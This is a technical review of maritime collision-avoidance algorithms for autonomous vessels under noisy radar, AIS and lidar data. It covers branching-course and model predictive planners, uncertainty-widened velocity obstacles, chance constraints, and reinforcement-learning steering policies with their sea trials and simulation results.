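The boat avoided collisions using radar alone, but Eriksen and colleagues later reported that the remaining noise in the speed and course estimates made it change its planned manoeuvre repeatedly. They also disliked the shape of the manoeuvres. The dynamic window assumes that own ship keeps turning at the same rate for the whole prediction, while a mariner normally alters course once and then steadies on the new heading.

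### Model predictive control

Model predictive control uses a model of own ship to predict the result of each candidate manoeuvre over a fixed time, called the horizon. It scores each result, carries out only the first part of the best plan, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Some versions search a continuous range of manoeuvres by following the gradient of the score, which is efficient but may not find a usable answer in time. Sample-based versions score a finite list of manoeuvres and choose the best, so they always return a manoeuvre. This suits the bottom layer of a collision avoidance system, which must respond without delay.

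A longer prediction horizon helps own ship act early but increases the position error caused by a wrong course estimate. For a target moving at 2.5 m/s, a course error of 20° puts the predicted position 48 m off after 55 seconds and 260 m off after five minutes. Replanning corrects old errors but also introduces new ones, so the designer has to keep predictive control steady through the choice of candidate maneuvers and cost function.

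### The branching-course algorithm

Eriksen and colleagues designed the branching-course algorithm to replace the dynamic window. The new algorithm receives a desired path and the radar tracks, runs every five seconds, and sends a planned course and speed to the controllers.

The candidate trajectories form a tree. At the first level, own ship can combine any of five speed changes with any of five course changes. Each of the 25 branches then splits into three course changes, and each of those into three more, which gives up to 225 trajectories. The levels last 5, 20 and 30 seconds, so the horizon is 55 seconds. Every course change takes five seconds. At the later levels, a straight run follows each course change, which makes the turn easier for other vessels to see.

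Each trajectory has the cost

G = w_al·align + w_av·avoid + w_t·tran.

The *align* term sums the distance and course deviation from the desired path, and the *avoid* term sums a penalty for every second spent near a target. The transitional cost, *tran*, is 0 if the first manoeuvre is the one closest to the current plan and 1 otherwise. In the trials, the weights on *align*, *avoid* and *tran* were 1, 6,000 and 4,200.

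Noise affects *avoid* most directly, so the designers made its penalty rise gradually. Three nested regions surround each target. Directly ahead of the target, the penalty is zero beyond 250 m, rises to 0.1 at 150 m and then climbs to 1 at 50 m. A position error of 25 m changes the penalty by only 0.025 in the outer region. With a single hard boundary, the same error could switch the penalty from 0 to 1. The regions extend further ahead and to starboard of the target than astern or to port, which gives lower penalties to manoeuvres that follow the crossing and head-on rules without forbidding the others.

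The transitional cost is the main defence against repeated replanning. Since 4,200/6,000 is 0.7, a new plan must reduce the total penalty by the amount that accrues in seven seconds where the penalty is 0.1. If it does not reduce the penalty, it must bring own ship about 76 m closer to its path on average over the horizon. A smaller apparent gain, which may be noise, does not change the plan. The cost jumps from 0 to 1, but target noise cannot trigger that jump directly because the cost compares own ship's plans with each other.

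### Seven trials in the Trondheimsfjord

The team tested the algorithm on 12 October 2017, again on the Telemetron. The target, a 12-metre converted lifeboat, held its course at about 2.5 m/s and never gave way.

| Encounter | Source of target data | Own ship's manoeuvre | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | AIS | Turned to port | 197.8 m |
| Head-on | Radar | Turned to starboard | 100.8 m |
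| Head-on, with two other vessels | Radar | Turned to starboard, then again for a ferry | 132.5 m |
| Target crossing from starboard | Radar | Turned to port and passed ahead | 214.0 m |
| Target crossing from starboard | Radar | Passed astern | 106.2 m |
| Overtaking | Radar | Passed on the target's port side | 127.3 m |
| Target crossing from port | Radar | Slowed and turned to starboard | 231.7 m |

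The second trial is the best evidence that the design works. The target's estimated course often swung by more than 20°, and the predicted passing distance varied widely, but the boat made one smooth turn. In the third trial, the swings reached 40° and the boat's track wobbled somewhat. Eriksen and colleagues attribute the wobble to the noise and suggest raising the transitional cost.

Other faults had different causes. The port turn in the first trial broke Rule 14 even though the AIS data were nearly free of noise. The planner favoured that turn because the boat happened to be slightly to port of its path. The two crossings from starboard had the same set-up but produced opposite manoeuvres. In the first, the boat crossed the target's bow. The designers accept this because the boat kept further away, but an officer on the other ship would have expected it to pass astern. During the overtaking,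 the radar picked up a navigation mark, the tracker treated it as a moving vessel, and the boat turned back towards its path too early.

These trials are good evidence that a small, agile boat can hold a plan while its estimates of the target's course swing by 20° or more. They are weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from the algorithm, because the team did not run the dynamic window in the same encounters. The target also held its course and speed, as the planner assumed. The passenger ferry in the third trial turned, and the tracker took some time to register the turn.

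### Later Norwegian work

Eriksen and Breivik (2019), in *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles*, changed the algorithm to reduce the wobble. They gave speed and course separate transitional costs, so that changing one no longer allowed the other to change without penalty. They also lengthened the first level of the tree from 5 to 20 seconds, so that each plan contained a turn followed by a straight run. In trials in September 2018, which added virtual islands, the closest distances to the lifeboat were 167.1 m head-on, 76.1 m crossing and 145.3 m overtaking.

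After the crossing, the boat returned to its path slowly because the transitional cost was slightly too high for a faster return to be worthwhile. A transitional cost applies whether an improvement is real or false, so a weight high enough to suppress all replanning due to noise will also delay the response when a target really turns.

The same university tried another design on the same boat, described by Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues in *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*. The program compares 39 options: 13 course changes, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, each at full speed, half speed or stopped. It simulates each option for five minutes, scores the worst moment with the worst target, adds penalties for effort and grounding, and picks the option with the lowest total. The coarse steps filter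 noise because an error changes the course only if it is large enough to make one at least 15° away look better.

This design handles uncertainty about the target by predicting several possible paths for it. The program uses the estimated course and speed, plus a higher and a lower value of each. These values differ from the estimates by up to one standard deviation plus a fixed allowance for a manoeuvre. The allowance is 5° for a starboard turn and 1° for a port turn, and 1 m/s for slowing down and 0.1 m/s for speeding up, because a vessel that follows the rules is more likely to turn to starboard or slow down.

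If a well-established track disappears, the program keeps predicting the target's position for a short time and reduces the target's weight in proportion to 1/t^q, where t is the time since the loss and q is at least 1. With q = 1, the weight after 20 seconds is half of what it was after 10. In one trial, the radar tracker produced two competing tracks for a single tug. When one ended, the other suddenly showed the tug crossing own ship's path, but own ship changed course only slightly. The tug was in fact crossing, and Kufoalor and colleagues attribute the mild reaction to the way the planner handles uncertain tracks.

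Algorithms that sort encounters into fixed categories are probably more sensitive to noise. In *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019) placed the branching-course algorithm under a longer-term planner that labels each target as head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. A target enters a category when its DCPA falls below 900 m and leaves it only above 2,000 m (time limits also apply), so a noisy DCPA cannot easily flip the label back and forth. They simulated the system with exact target data, but expect the longer-term planner to need cleaner estimates than the branching-course algorithm.

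Later sea trials differed from earlier ones mainly in the tracks given to the planner. Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023) used camera tracks in *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*. Hem, Brekke and colleagues (2024) used fused radar and AIS tracks in *Autonomous Marine Collision Avoidance With Sensor Fusion of AIS and Radar*, where a six-metre boat avoided two target vessels as intended.

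### Velocity obstacles with bounded uncertainty

The Norwegian planners are designed to avoid reacting to errors in the target estimate. A planner can also allow for an error of up to a stated size and choose a velocity that is safe for every target state within that limit. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) does this for both position and velocity.

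Take position first, and suppose the target is somewhere within e_p metres of its estimated position. Own ship, moving relative to the target, must stay at least R from every point where the target might be. The nearest such point to own ship's relative path can be up to e_p closer than the estimate, so the path must miss the estimated position by R + e_p. The circle grows by e_p, and the half-angle of the cone becomes

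θ′ = arcsin((R + e_p)/d).

In the crossing example, a limit of 100 m widens the half-angle from 6.1° to 8.1°. At a distance of 1,000 m, the same limit widens it from 17.5° to 23.6°. If the estimated distance is less than R + e_p, the formula has no solution, because the vessels may already be too close.

The estimate of the target's velocity may also be wrong by up to e_v in any direction. The velocity obstacle is the cone shifted by the target's velocity, so each possible velocity puts it in a slightly different place. Together, these cones cover the original cone with both edges moved outwards by e_v. In the example, allowing for a position error of up to 100 m increases the smallest safe starboard turn from 18° to 21°, and also allowing for a velocity error of up to 1 m/s increases it to 30°. Larger turns are easier for other ships to see, so allowing for these errors also helps the ship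 comply with Rule 8.

Patil and colleagues then replace each cone with a straight boundary on the side that the COLREGs prefer. The permitted velocities now form a convex region, one without dents or holes, and a standard solver finds the one closest to the desired velocity. In two simulated encounters where all vessels started at 10 m/s, own ship stayed at least 552 m from a single head-on vessel in the first and at least 597 m from a head-on and a crossing vessel in the second. The solver took less than 6 milliseconds each time.

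The speed is impressive, but these runs are weak evidence of robustness to noise. The results report neither the size of the uncertainty limits nor any noise added to the target data, and they include no comparison with the ordinary velocity obstacle. The geometry guarantees separation only while the errors stay within their limits, the target holds its course and speed, and own ship can reach the chosen velocity quickly.

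Dietrich and colleagues show that calculating separate ranges for DCPA and TCPA loses information, because the extreme values may belong to different states. An alarm that sounds whenever both ranges include dangerous values can therefore be false. For example, a target 1,000 m away may be coming straight at own ship at 2 m/s, which gives a DCPA of zero in 500 seconds, or passing at 10 m/s on a line 30° off, which gives a DCPA of 500 m in 87 seconds. The separate ranges suggest a possible collision in 87 seconds, though neither motion leads to one that soon. An uncertainty-aware velocity obstacle avoids this false alarm by keeping each possible velocity paired with the outcome it would produce.

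### Worst-case limits or a permitted probability

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so any worst-case limit must cut off part of the distribution. A probabilistic constraint, also called a chance constraint, makes the accepted risk explicit by requiring the probability of coming too close to stay below some δ.

For a single pass on a known side, assume that the error in the predicted passing distance is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. To keep the probability of passing closer than R at or below δ, own ship must plan to pass at a distance of at least R + z·σ, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ.

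| Permitted probability δ | z | Extra margin if σ = 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 164 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 233 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 309 m |

A worst-case limit of three standard deviations, or 300 m, would have nearly the same effect as a probability δ of 0.1%. A probability is easier to relate to a safety target, and the margin shrinks automatically as the target's track becomes more accurate.

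Planners need the collision probability for many trajectories, time steps and targets, which takes a lot of computation. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), which deals with robots among moving obstacles, calls the full calculation computationally prohibitive and replaces it with a simpler probabilistic collision check for each sampled trajectory. Even if a planner limits the risk at each time step, the risk over the whole encounter can be higher. If a plan has 60 time steps with a 1% risk at each, the total risk can be anywhere from 1% to 60%, depending on how the errors at different steps are related.

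The bigger weakness of a probabilistic margin is its error model. A δ of 0.1% depends on the far tail of the error distribution, where there are few data, and the AIS course errors off Zhoushan had a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. If a track carries another ship's course, the error may be far larger than any calculated margin. Worst-case limits fail in the same situation, but the designer's assumptions are easier to see. A probabilistic margin seems the better choice for a well-tracked ship in open water, while a generous fixed limit is probably safer for a track only a few scans old.

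### When wide margins leave no way out

Critics object that wide margins can rule out every manoeuvre in crowded water. For the crossing example, the next table shows the range of courses that one target rules out at 8 m/s, first at the original distance and then at 1,000 m on the same bearing.

| Allowance for error | Target at 2,828 m | Target at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22° | 62° |
| Position within 100 m | 29° | 83° |
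| Position within 100 m, velocity within 1 m/s | 48° | 106° |

At 1,000 m, four targets could block every course at that speed if the courses they blocked did not overlap much. Without any allowance, it would take six. Shoals and the COLREGs' preference for starboard turns reduce the choice further. The straight boundaries that Patil and colleagues use also fix in advance the side on which own ship passes each target, so the solver can fail to find a permitted velocity even when one exists on another side.

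One proposed response is to stop the ship if the planning problem has no solution. Rule 8 of the COLREGs allows a vessel to slow down or stop, and doing so gives it more time to assess the situation. But a large ship cannot stop quickly, and a stationary ship may still be in the path of a vessel that fails to give way. Stopping is therefore a doubtful last resort for a loaded tanker, though it is reasonable for a small ferry.

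Soft penalties are a stronger response. The branching-course algorithm and the 39-option planner penalize passing near a target rather than forbidding it, so they still return the least bad option when every option is bad. Kufoalor and colleagues note that, for this reason, their widened predictions cannot make the problem unsolvable. But soft penalties do not guarantee any margin. Own ship may enter a region that the designer meant to keep clear, depending on hand-tuned weights.

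Designers can also shrink the forbidden region. Limiting the velocity obstacle to conflicts in the next few minutes removes distant vessels from the calculation, though it may delay a manoeuvre that should come early. Acting sooner helps more, because the same error limits rule out less than half as many courses at 2,828 m as at 1,000 m. Better information narrows the limits. For example, *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) describes a method that assigns a higher penalty to targets with more uncertain intentions and favours manoeuvres likely to reveal which side the other vessel intends to pass on.

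The objection therefore applies to fixed, hard margins in dense traffic, but not to allowing for uncertainty in general. It is still unclear how well the softer methods work in dense traffic. The busiest Norwegian trial described above involved only three other vessels. One simulation of the three-layer system included five moving vessels, but the system was given their exact positions and motion.

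## Training a steering policy on noisy sensor readings

Engineers choose the margins and weights that limit the effect of noise on velocity obstacle and predictive planners, but a learned policy acquires its response to noise by trial and error in a simulator. In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained a policy to steer a container ship around an obstacle using raw lidar readings, with no tracker to smooth them, and gave it the variance of the noise as an extra input. Most earlier studies they reviewed had either assumed perfect sensors or concentrated on filtering out the noise.

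### Reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state, and chooses an action. The simulator responds with a new state and a number, the reward. Training aims for the highest return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy.

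Lee and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method suited to actions on a continuous scale, such as rudder angles. It trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy, with the state as its input and a rudder command as its output. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s if the actor chooses all later actions. Training repeats four steps:

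1. The actor produces a rudder command, and the program adds a random amount so that the ship also tries other commands.
2. The simulator moves the ship forward by one second. The program stores the state, command, reward and next state.
3. From a random sample of these records, the program calculates a corrected estimate for the critic, y = r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the actor's command there. It then adjusts the critic to reduce (y − Q(s, a))².
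4. The program adjusts the actor towards commands that the critic rates more highly.

Suppose the reward is 2, γ is 0.99 and the critic estimates a return of 100 from the next state. Then y is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101, and if the critic's estimate for the current state and action was 95, training raises it. Since y depends on the critic's own output, errors can reinforce themselves, so DDPG calculates y with slowly updated copies of both networks. After training, only the actor steers the ship.

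### The ship, the lidar and the rewards

The simulated ship is the S-175, a standard container ship design 175 m long and 25.4 m wide. It starts at 10.4 m/s on a straight path. Its propeller revolutions stay constant, so the agent can only steer. Rudder commands are capped at 10° either way to limit rolling. In each training episode, a circular obstacle with a radius of 100 m lies 2,000 to 3,500 m along the path.

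A lidar amidships measures 41 distances across a forward view of 225°, out to 1,341 m. At the ship's speed, about two minutes pass between the first possible detection and a collision. The simulator adds a Gaussian error to each distance. For each episode, it draws the variance σ² at random between 0 and 25 m², so the standard deviation is at most 5 m.

The actor has 57 inputs: the 41 distances, the variance, and 15 numbers that describe the ship's heading, speeds, rate of turn and position relative to the path, with their rates of change. Its only output is the commanded rudder angle.

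The reward is the sum of four terms, in which every k is a positive constant:

- **Path following:** k₁ + k₂/(e² + k₃) + k₄/(h² + k₅ + k₆·|e|). This rises as the distance from the path, e, and the heading error, h, approach zero. The bonus k₁ applies only within 12.7 m of the path.
- **Nominal navigation:** a penalty on the squares of the sideways speed, the rate of turn and their rates of change.
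- **Actuator control:** a penalty on the squares of the rudder command and of how quickly it changes.
- **Collision avoidance:** k₁₃·d − k₁₄, which rises with the distance d to the obstacle.

None of these terms contains σ². Noise affects the return mainly through the collision criterion, which ends the episode when the distance to the obstacle falls to 12.7 m and so removes all later rewards.

Training agent A took 5,820 episodes and about 44 hours on 30 processor cores and a graphics card. Lee and colleagues then trained agent B in the same way but without the variance input.

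### What the two agents did

With the obstacle 2,500 m along the path, agent A steered harder when the lidar was noisy. As σ² rose from 0 to 25, agent A's total rudder use grew by 25%, and its rudder command at the closest point to the obstacle grew from 6.0° to 7.8°. Agent B's total rudder use grew by 10%, and its command at the closest point stayed at 9.7°.

Lee and colleagues judged both agents by the ship's distance from the path when the lidar first detects the obstacle and by the clearance metric, the smallest detected distance to the obstacle. The limit for both is 12.7 m, half the ship's width. For the clearance metric, that limit makes sense only for an obstacle directly to the side, where a true distance of 12.7 m from the lidar means contact with the hull. The bow is 87.5 m ahead of the lidar, so an obstacle straight ahead would touch the ship at that distance.

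| σ² (m²) | σ (m) | A: distance from path (m) | A: clearance metric (m) | B: clearance metric (m) | B's fall since σ² = 0, as a multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 40.4 | 31.8 | – |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 42.9 | 19.6 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 50.2 | 17.0 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 58.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 64.3 | – | – |

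Agent A remains robust up to a noise variance 132% above the training maximum, and agent B only up to 76% above it. Agent A reaches the path-following limit at σ² = 58 because it starts to leave the path before the lidar detects the obstacle. Its clearance metric is still rising at that variance. Agent B stays within a metre of the path but breaks the clearance limit at σ² = 44.

A deviation of 12.7 m is harmless in open water, and Lee and colleagues call the path limit stringent, since ships commonly allow a few nautical miles. The limits are only 52% and 33% above the training maximum when measured in standard deviation, which is in metres like the error. The margins look wider as percentages of variance.

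### Did agent B really pass closer?

Agent B's clearance metric may have fallen because of noise in the readings rather than because the ship moved closer to the obstacle, since the agent's steering hardly changed. The last column of the table shows that the metric is 2.6 to 2.9 standard deviations below its noise-free value at every noise level. The smallest of many noisy readings falls in this way even when the true distance stays the same. For example, the lowest of 200 independent readings of one distance is on average about 2.7 standard deviations too low.

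The clearance metric therefore probably came from the noisy lidar, and agent B probably passed the obstacle at about the same true distance every time. Lee and colleagues do not draw this inference, but two details of their study support it. They reused the same random seeds, so a larger σ would enlarge the same errors. They also explain that, for an identical manoeuvre, more noise makes the collision criterion more likely to trigger, which would happen only if the criterion used noisy distances.

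If so, agent B's limit of σ² = 44 is the noise level at which a false reading falls below 12.7 m while the ship is still about 32 m from the obstacle. Agent A's metric would be too low for the same reason. Adding back 2.7 standard deviations puts its clearance near 85 m at σ² = 60 and removes the odd dip at σ² = 10. The variance input would then have increased the clearance more than the published figures show, but it would not have prevented a collision, because agent B would not have been about to collide. The simulator has the exact distance between the ship and the obstacle, so reporting it would show whether this explanation is correct.

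Agent B also earned the higher return, 771 with and without noise, while agent A earned 708 without noise and 696 at σ² = 25. B also did better across the obstacle positions in the last 150 training episodes, with a median return of 720 compared with 634 for A. Agent A's wide berth therefore scored worse under the reward function, and it may partly result from less successful training. The comparison uses only one trained agent of each kind, and a second training run could produce different behavior.

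Lee and colleagues attribute agent A's larger manoeuvres to its critic, which predicted lower returns when the variance was high. The high variance must also have changed how the critic ranked the rudder angles, because if the critic lowered its estimate equally for every angle, the best angle would stay the same.

### Giving the policy a false variance

In these simulations, the variance sets the size of the sensor errors and is also an input to the policy. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by generating noise with one variance and giving agent A another. Changing the actual noise changed the rudder commands by a standard deviation of 0.4° to 0.5°, while changing only the variance given to the agent changed them by 1.5° to 1.6°.

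When agent A received perfect readings but a stated variance of 25, it steered much as it did in real noise. When it received noisy readings but a stated variance of 0, it steered much as it did in clear conditions, though less smoothly. Its extra caution thus depends almost entirely on the stated variance, which the simulator supplies exactly. On a real ship, other software would have to estimate the variance. If that estimate stayed low as fog thickened, the ship would lose its extra clearance when it needed it most.

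A follow-up study made use of this dependence. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Towards robust deep reinforcement learning agent for the path following*, used the same ship and training range, and deliberately gave the policy a false variance while it followed a path:

| Variance given to the policy | Highest actual σ² at which the ship stayed within 12.7 m of the path |
|---|---|
| The true value | 53 m² |
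| Always 0 | 1,442 m² |
| Always 25 | 784 m² |

When the noise in the measured distances had a variance of 1,442 m² (a standard deviation of 38 m) and the policy received that value as input, it put the rudder hard over and the ship went in a circle. When the policy received a variance of 0 with the same noise, the ship followed the path. The failure therefore came from a variance input far outside the training range, not from the noisy distances alone.

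Lee and Kim's method of falsely stating a variance of 0 makes path following more robust, as they intended. But they don't report how far the ship stays from obstacles, and the earlier results suggest that this method makes the ship pass closer to them. Capping the stated variance at 25, the highest value in training, looks like a better compromise because it would avoid unfamiliar inputs while preserving the caution the policy learned for noisy conditions. The cap would still need to be tested with obstacles.

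A policy can also receive uncertainty as a map. In *Depth-Constrained ASV Navigation with Deep RL and Limited Sensing* (2025), a small craft has to avoid the shoreline and water that is too deep. Giving its policy a map of estimated depth, updated as the craft moves, improved both training and transfer. According to the paper, a standard way of calculating uncertainty can underestimate it where measurements are sparse. A map with this error would mislead a policy in the same way as a variance that is too low.

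### Limits of the container ship simulation

The only obstacle is stationary, so the agent never has to estimate another ship's course, work out which ship should give way or respond when the other ship turns. Its training therefore covers neither the COLREGs nor the velocity errors that cause most of the problems for planners. Training also leaves out wind, current and waves, and the agent cannot slow down.

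The lidar also has an unusually long range and large error. Its range is 1,341 m, whereas detection in the Norwegian trials was reliable only to 50 m, and its standard deviation of 5 m is hundreds of times the usual error of a lidar. The readings are closer to those of a radar that scans every second.

Like other simple Gaussian models, this one leaves out missed and false detections. It also treats every beam angle as exact. The beams are 5.63° apart, which is close enough to guarantee detection of the 100-metre obstacle. But at 300 m the gap between beams is 29 m, so a small boat could fit between two of them.

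Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study uses a single obstacle and a generic noise model, and that it leaves out weather and angular error. Within those limits, the study shows that a policy can learn to adjust its manoeuvre to a stated noise level.

### Separating an uncertain outcome from an unreliable track

The variance input helps only if it is accurate. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where it is not. In its simulations, an unmanned surface vehicle (USV) tracks moving vessels with Kalman filters. Each filter estimates the uncertainty of its track, and that estimate is too low if the sensor has become noisier than the filter assumes.

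The method distinguishes two reasons to give less weight to a training example. The return may be hard to predict even from a correct track, because similar encounters end in different ways. Or the track may be wrong, so the critic trains on a situation that never existed. A critic that accounts only for unpredictable returns can assign high confidence to wrong estimates if the wrong tracks happen to produce consistent returns.

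For the first kind, the critic predicts both the return m and its variance s². For the second, the software calculates a trust factor for each track:

t = 1/(1 + ‖P_f − P_m‖)

P_f is the filter's stated uncertainty, in matrix form. P_m is an estimate of the actual uncertainty, based on how far new measurements fall from the filter's predictions. The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the two. If they agree, t is 1, and it falls towards 0 as they diverge. When several vessels pose a risk, the lowest trust factor counts. Training then minimises

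L = ½·t·[ln s² + (y − m)²/s²],

where y is again the corrected estimate of the return. The effect of an error y − m on the predicted return is proportional to t/s². With t = 1 and s² = 1, the example has full weight. If the return is less predictable, with s² = 4, and the trust factor is 0.5, the weight drops to one eighth.

The trust factor can detect only errors that make measurements disagree with predictions. It would probably miss a constant bias, because the filter would follow the shifted positions and its predictions would match them. The factor also applies only during training. At sea, the policy has to act on whatever track it has, so a separate safety layer checks its commands.

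### A safety layer that allows for braking and turning

The safety layer starts from the velocity obstacle, widened for position uncertainty. It uses an uncertainty at least as large as both P_f and P_m, so an overconfident filter cannot shrink the margin by itself. However, a widened cone rules out many velocities that are still safe for the moment because own ship has room to brake or turn. For a target outside the safety radius and getting closer, the layer therefore calculates

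H = v_s²/tan²α − v_c² + 2·a·q²·Δ + (Δ/T)².

Here v_c is the closing speed, v_s is the sideways part of the relative velocity, and α is the half-angle of the widened cone. Δ is the distance left before the target reaches the safety radius, a is the available deceleration, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how directly braking acts along the line to the target. T is the time own ship needs to make a quarter turn. The first two terms cancel on the edge of the cone, and the last two are the allowances for braking and turning.

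At the turning acceleration used in the study, a boat that is not yet rotating takes about 2.5 seconds to make a quarter turn. If it heads straight for a target at 1.2 m/s, the turning allowance alone keeps H above zero as long as the target is more than 3 m away. An ordinary velocity obstacle would forbid that velocity at any distance.

The layer takes the policy's thrust and turning moment, adds a push to starboard in head-on and give-way crossing encounters, and looks for the nearest commands that keep H from falling below zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps one target outside the safety radius if the target holds its velocity and suitable commands always exist. With several ships, the layer may have to relax the condition, and the proof no longer applies.

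### How well the credibility-aware method worked

The simulated boats were 2 m long and moved in a square arena 32 m wide. In the first experiment, own ship had to cross the arena among three to six other boats. For three seconds in each run, the measurements were two seconds old and had 100 times their normal variance, while the filters still assumed normal conditions. The team trained each learned method five times and tested each resulting policy in 800 scenarios.

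| Method | Success | Standard deviation between training runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance and trust factor | 91.4% | 4.2 points | 8.5% |
| Learned variance only | 86.1% | 12.6 points | 13.7% |
| Conventional critic | 79.7% | 11.6 points | 20.2% |
| Model predictive control | 33.6% | – | 61.3% |

Two other learned methods succeeded in 76% and 82% of runs. Comparing the first two rows best isolates the trust factor's effect, and their 5-point difference in success is not statistically significant. But the trust factor significantly increased the average minimum distance, from 2.64 to 2.92 m. Its results also varied less between training runs, which matters because a developer will normally deploy the policy from only one run. Five runs are too few to confirm either the higher success rate or the smaller variation.

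The poor result for model predictive control is weak evidence against that approach. The tested controller took 298 milliseconds per decision in a system that acts every 100 milliseconds, and other versions have steered real boats using noisy radar tracks.

A second experiment tested the safety layer with three to ten other vessels. The same policy succeeded in 83.6% of runs without a safety layer, 88.0% with an existing layer based on velocity obstacles, and 93.6% with the new one. With ten vessels, more than in training, the success rate was 82.0% with the new layer and 68.5% with the existing one. The new layer took 3.4 milliseconds per decision.

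Compliance with the traffic rules was much worse. Across these scenarios, own ship handled only 52% of head-on and give-way crossing encounters correctly, up from 49% without the layer. To count as correct, a manoeuvre had to be timely, substantial and safe, and pass on a valid side. A system that follows the rules in about half of these encounters is not ready for mixed traffic, although the arena is far more crowded than most waters, which makes compliance harder.

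The other vessels also held a constant course and speed while moving, as the filters assumed. In real traffic, a sudden turn would also make measurements disagree with predictions, lowering the trust factor even if the sensor worked perfectly. The critic would then learn less from encounters in which the other ship manoeuvres. Zhang and colleagues plan to add turning and accelerating targets.

### Other learned policies under noise

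*Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on several types of sensor noise at once. The method groups the training examples by noise type and concentrates on the groups with the largest errors, so that good results in easy conditions do not offset poor ones in hard conditions. The simulated boat used lidar and had to reach a goal among six obstacles and four vortices.

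The steering policy trained on noisy sensor readings succeeded in 63% of runs at the lowest noise level and 42% at the highest, compared with 61% and 37% for the same type of network without this training. These gains of 2 and 5 percentage points are small, and at the highest noise level the boat still collided in 55% of runs.

The team also tried a strategy that becomes more cautious as obstacles get closer. At the highest noise level, it reduced collisions to 50%, but success also fell, to 30%, because the boat often ran out of time. At the lowest noise level, it increased collisions from 37% to 49%. The strategy relies on the same noisy lidar for the distance to obstacles, so false readings can trigger unnecessary caution. Agent A's caution depended on a separate estimate of the noise, which avoids that problem as long as the estimate is right.

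Noise can also disable a safety layer while leaving the policy beneath it almost unaffected. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JaxNaviSim*, trained a policy to imitate recorded ship movements around Singapore. They added a layer that predicts where nearby ships will be over the next 160 seconds and changes commands that would lead to a collision. They then added Gaussian errors to the positions of the other ships. The table shows the share of runs with a collision in two anchorages:

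| Error in observed positions | First anchorage, policy alone | First anchorage, with safety layer | Second anchorage, policy alone | Second anchorage, with safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 1.1% | 45.7% | 3.6% |
| σ = 10 m | 19.4% | 18.2% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| σ = 25 m | 19.4% | 26.1% | 45.5% | 50.2% |
| σ = 50 m | 19.6% | 28.6% | 45.5% | 53.4% |

A position error of 10 m, roughly the accuracy of satellite positioning, removed about 94% of the layer's benefit. At 25 m, the ship was safer without the layer. The layer calculates each ship's velocity from two positions taken 10 seconds apart. With σ = 10 m, the velocity has a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s in each direction, which grows to a position error of about 226 m over 160 seconds. An anchored ship can therefore appear to be moving into own ship's path. The layer also allows no extra clearance for these errors. Smoothing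 the positions with a tracker, or using a margin that grows with the prediction time, should help, but Pham and colleagues tested neither.

The policy's own insensitivity to noise is a doubtful advantage, since it collided in a fifth to almost half of runs even with perfect data. It may be insensitive because it makes little use of the other ships' positions. With delays of 10 to 30 seconds, the layer kept at least 95% of its benefit, but about 90% of the nearby ships were at anchor, so their old positions were almost as accurate as new ones. The same delays would probably matter much more in moving traffic.

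Few learned policies have steered a full-size vessel. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one entirely in simulation, then ran it without retraining on a 17-ton unmanned vessel in congested waters. They believe this is the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of that size. The policy combines radar, AIS and nautical charts and uses a series of past observations, whereas agent A used only the latest scan. A velocity obstacle check removes unsafe headings from the policy's choices.

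The team varied the simulator's conditions during training, a technique called domain randomisation, to prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the sea. The trial shows that a policy trained this way can work with real sensor data. It is weaker evidence that the policy is robust to noise, because a successful passage does not show how much larger the sensor errors could have been before the vessel came too close to another.

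## Changing speed and manoeuvre when perception degrades

The learned policy for the container ship could only steer. When a real ship's sensors become unreliable, it can also slow down, keep further away from other vessels, alert a human operator or stop. Each of these has drawbacks, so the ship needs a running estimate of how dangerous its situation is.

### Risk as probability and consequence

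Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, describe risk as a set of triplets, each with a hazardous event, its probability and its consequences. To compare two manoeuvres, software has to reduce each manoeuvre's set to one number, and the choice of number can change which manoeuvre the software selects.

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, give the consequences of a collision or grounding these weights:

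| Severity | Typical outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No accident, or light contact without damage | 0 |
| Marginal | Cosmetic damage | 4 |
| Moderate | Damage to hull, propeller or rudder, minor injuries at most | 16 |
| Critical | Hull breach, serious injuries or a small fuel spill | 64 |
| Catastrophic | Deaths, loss of the ship or a large oil spill | 256 |

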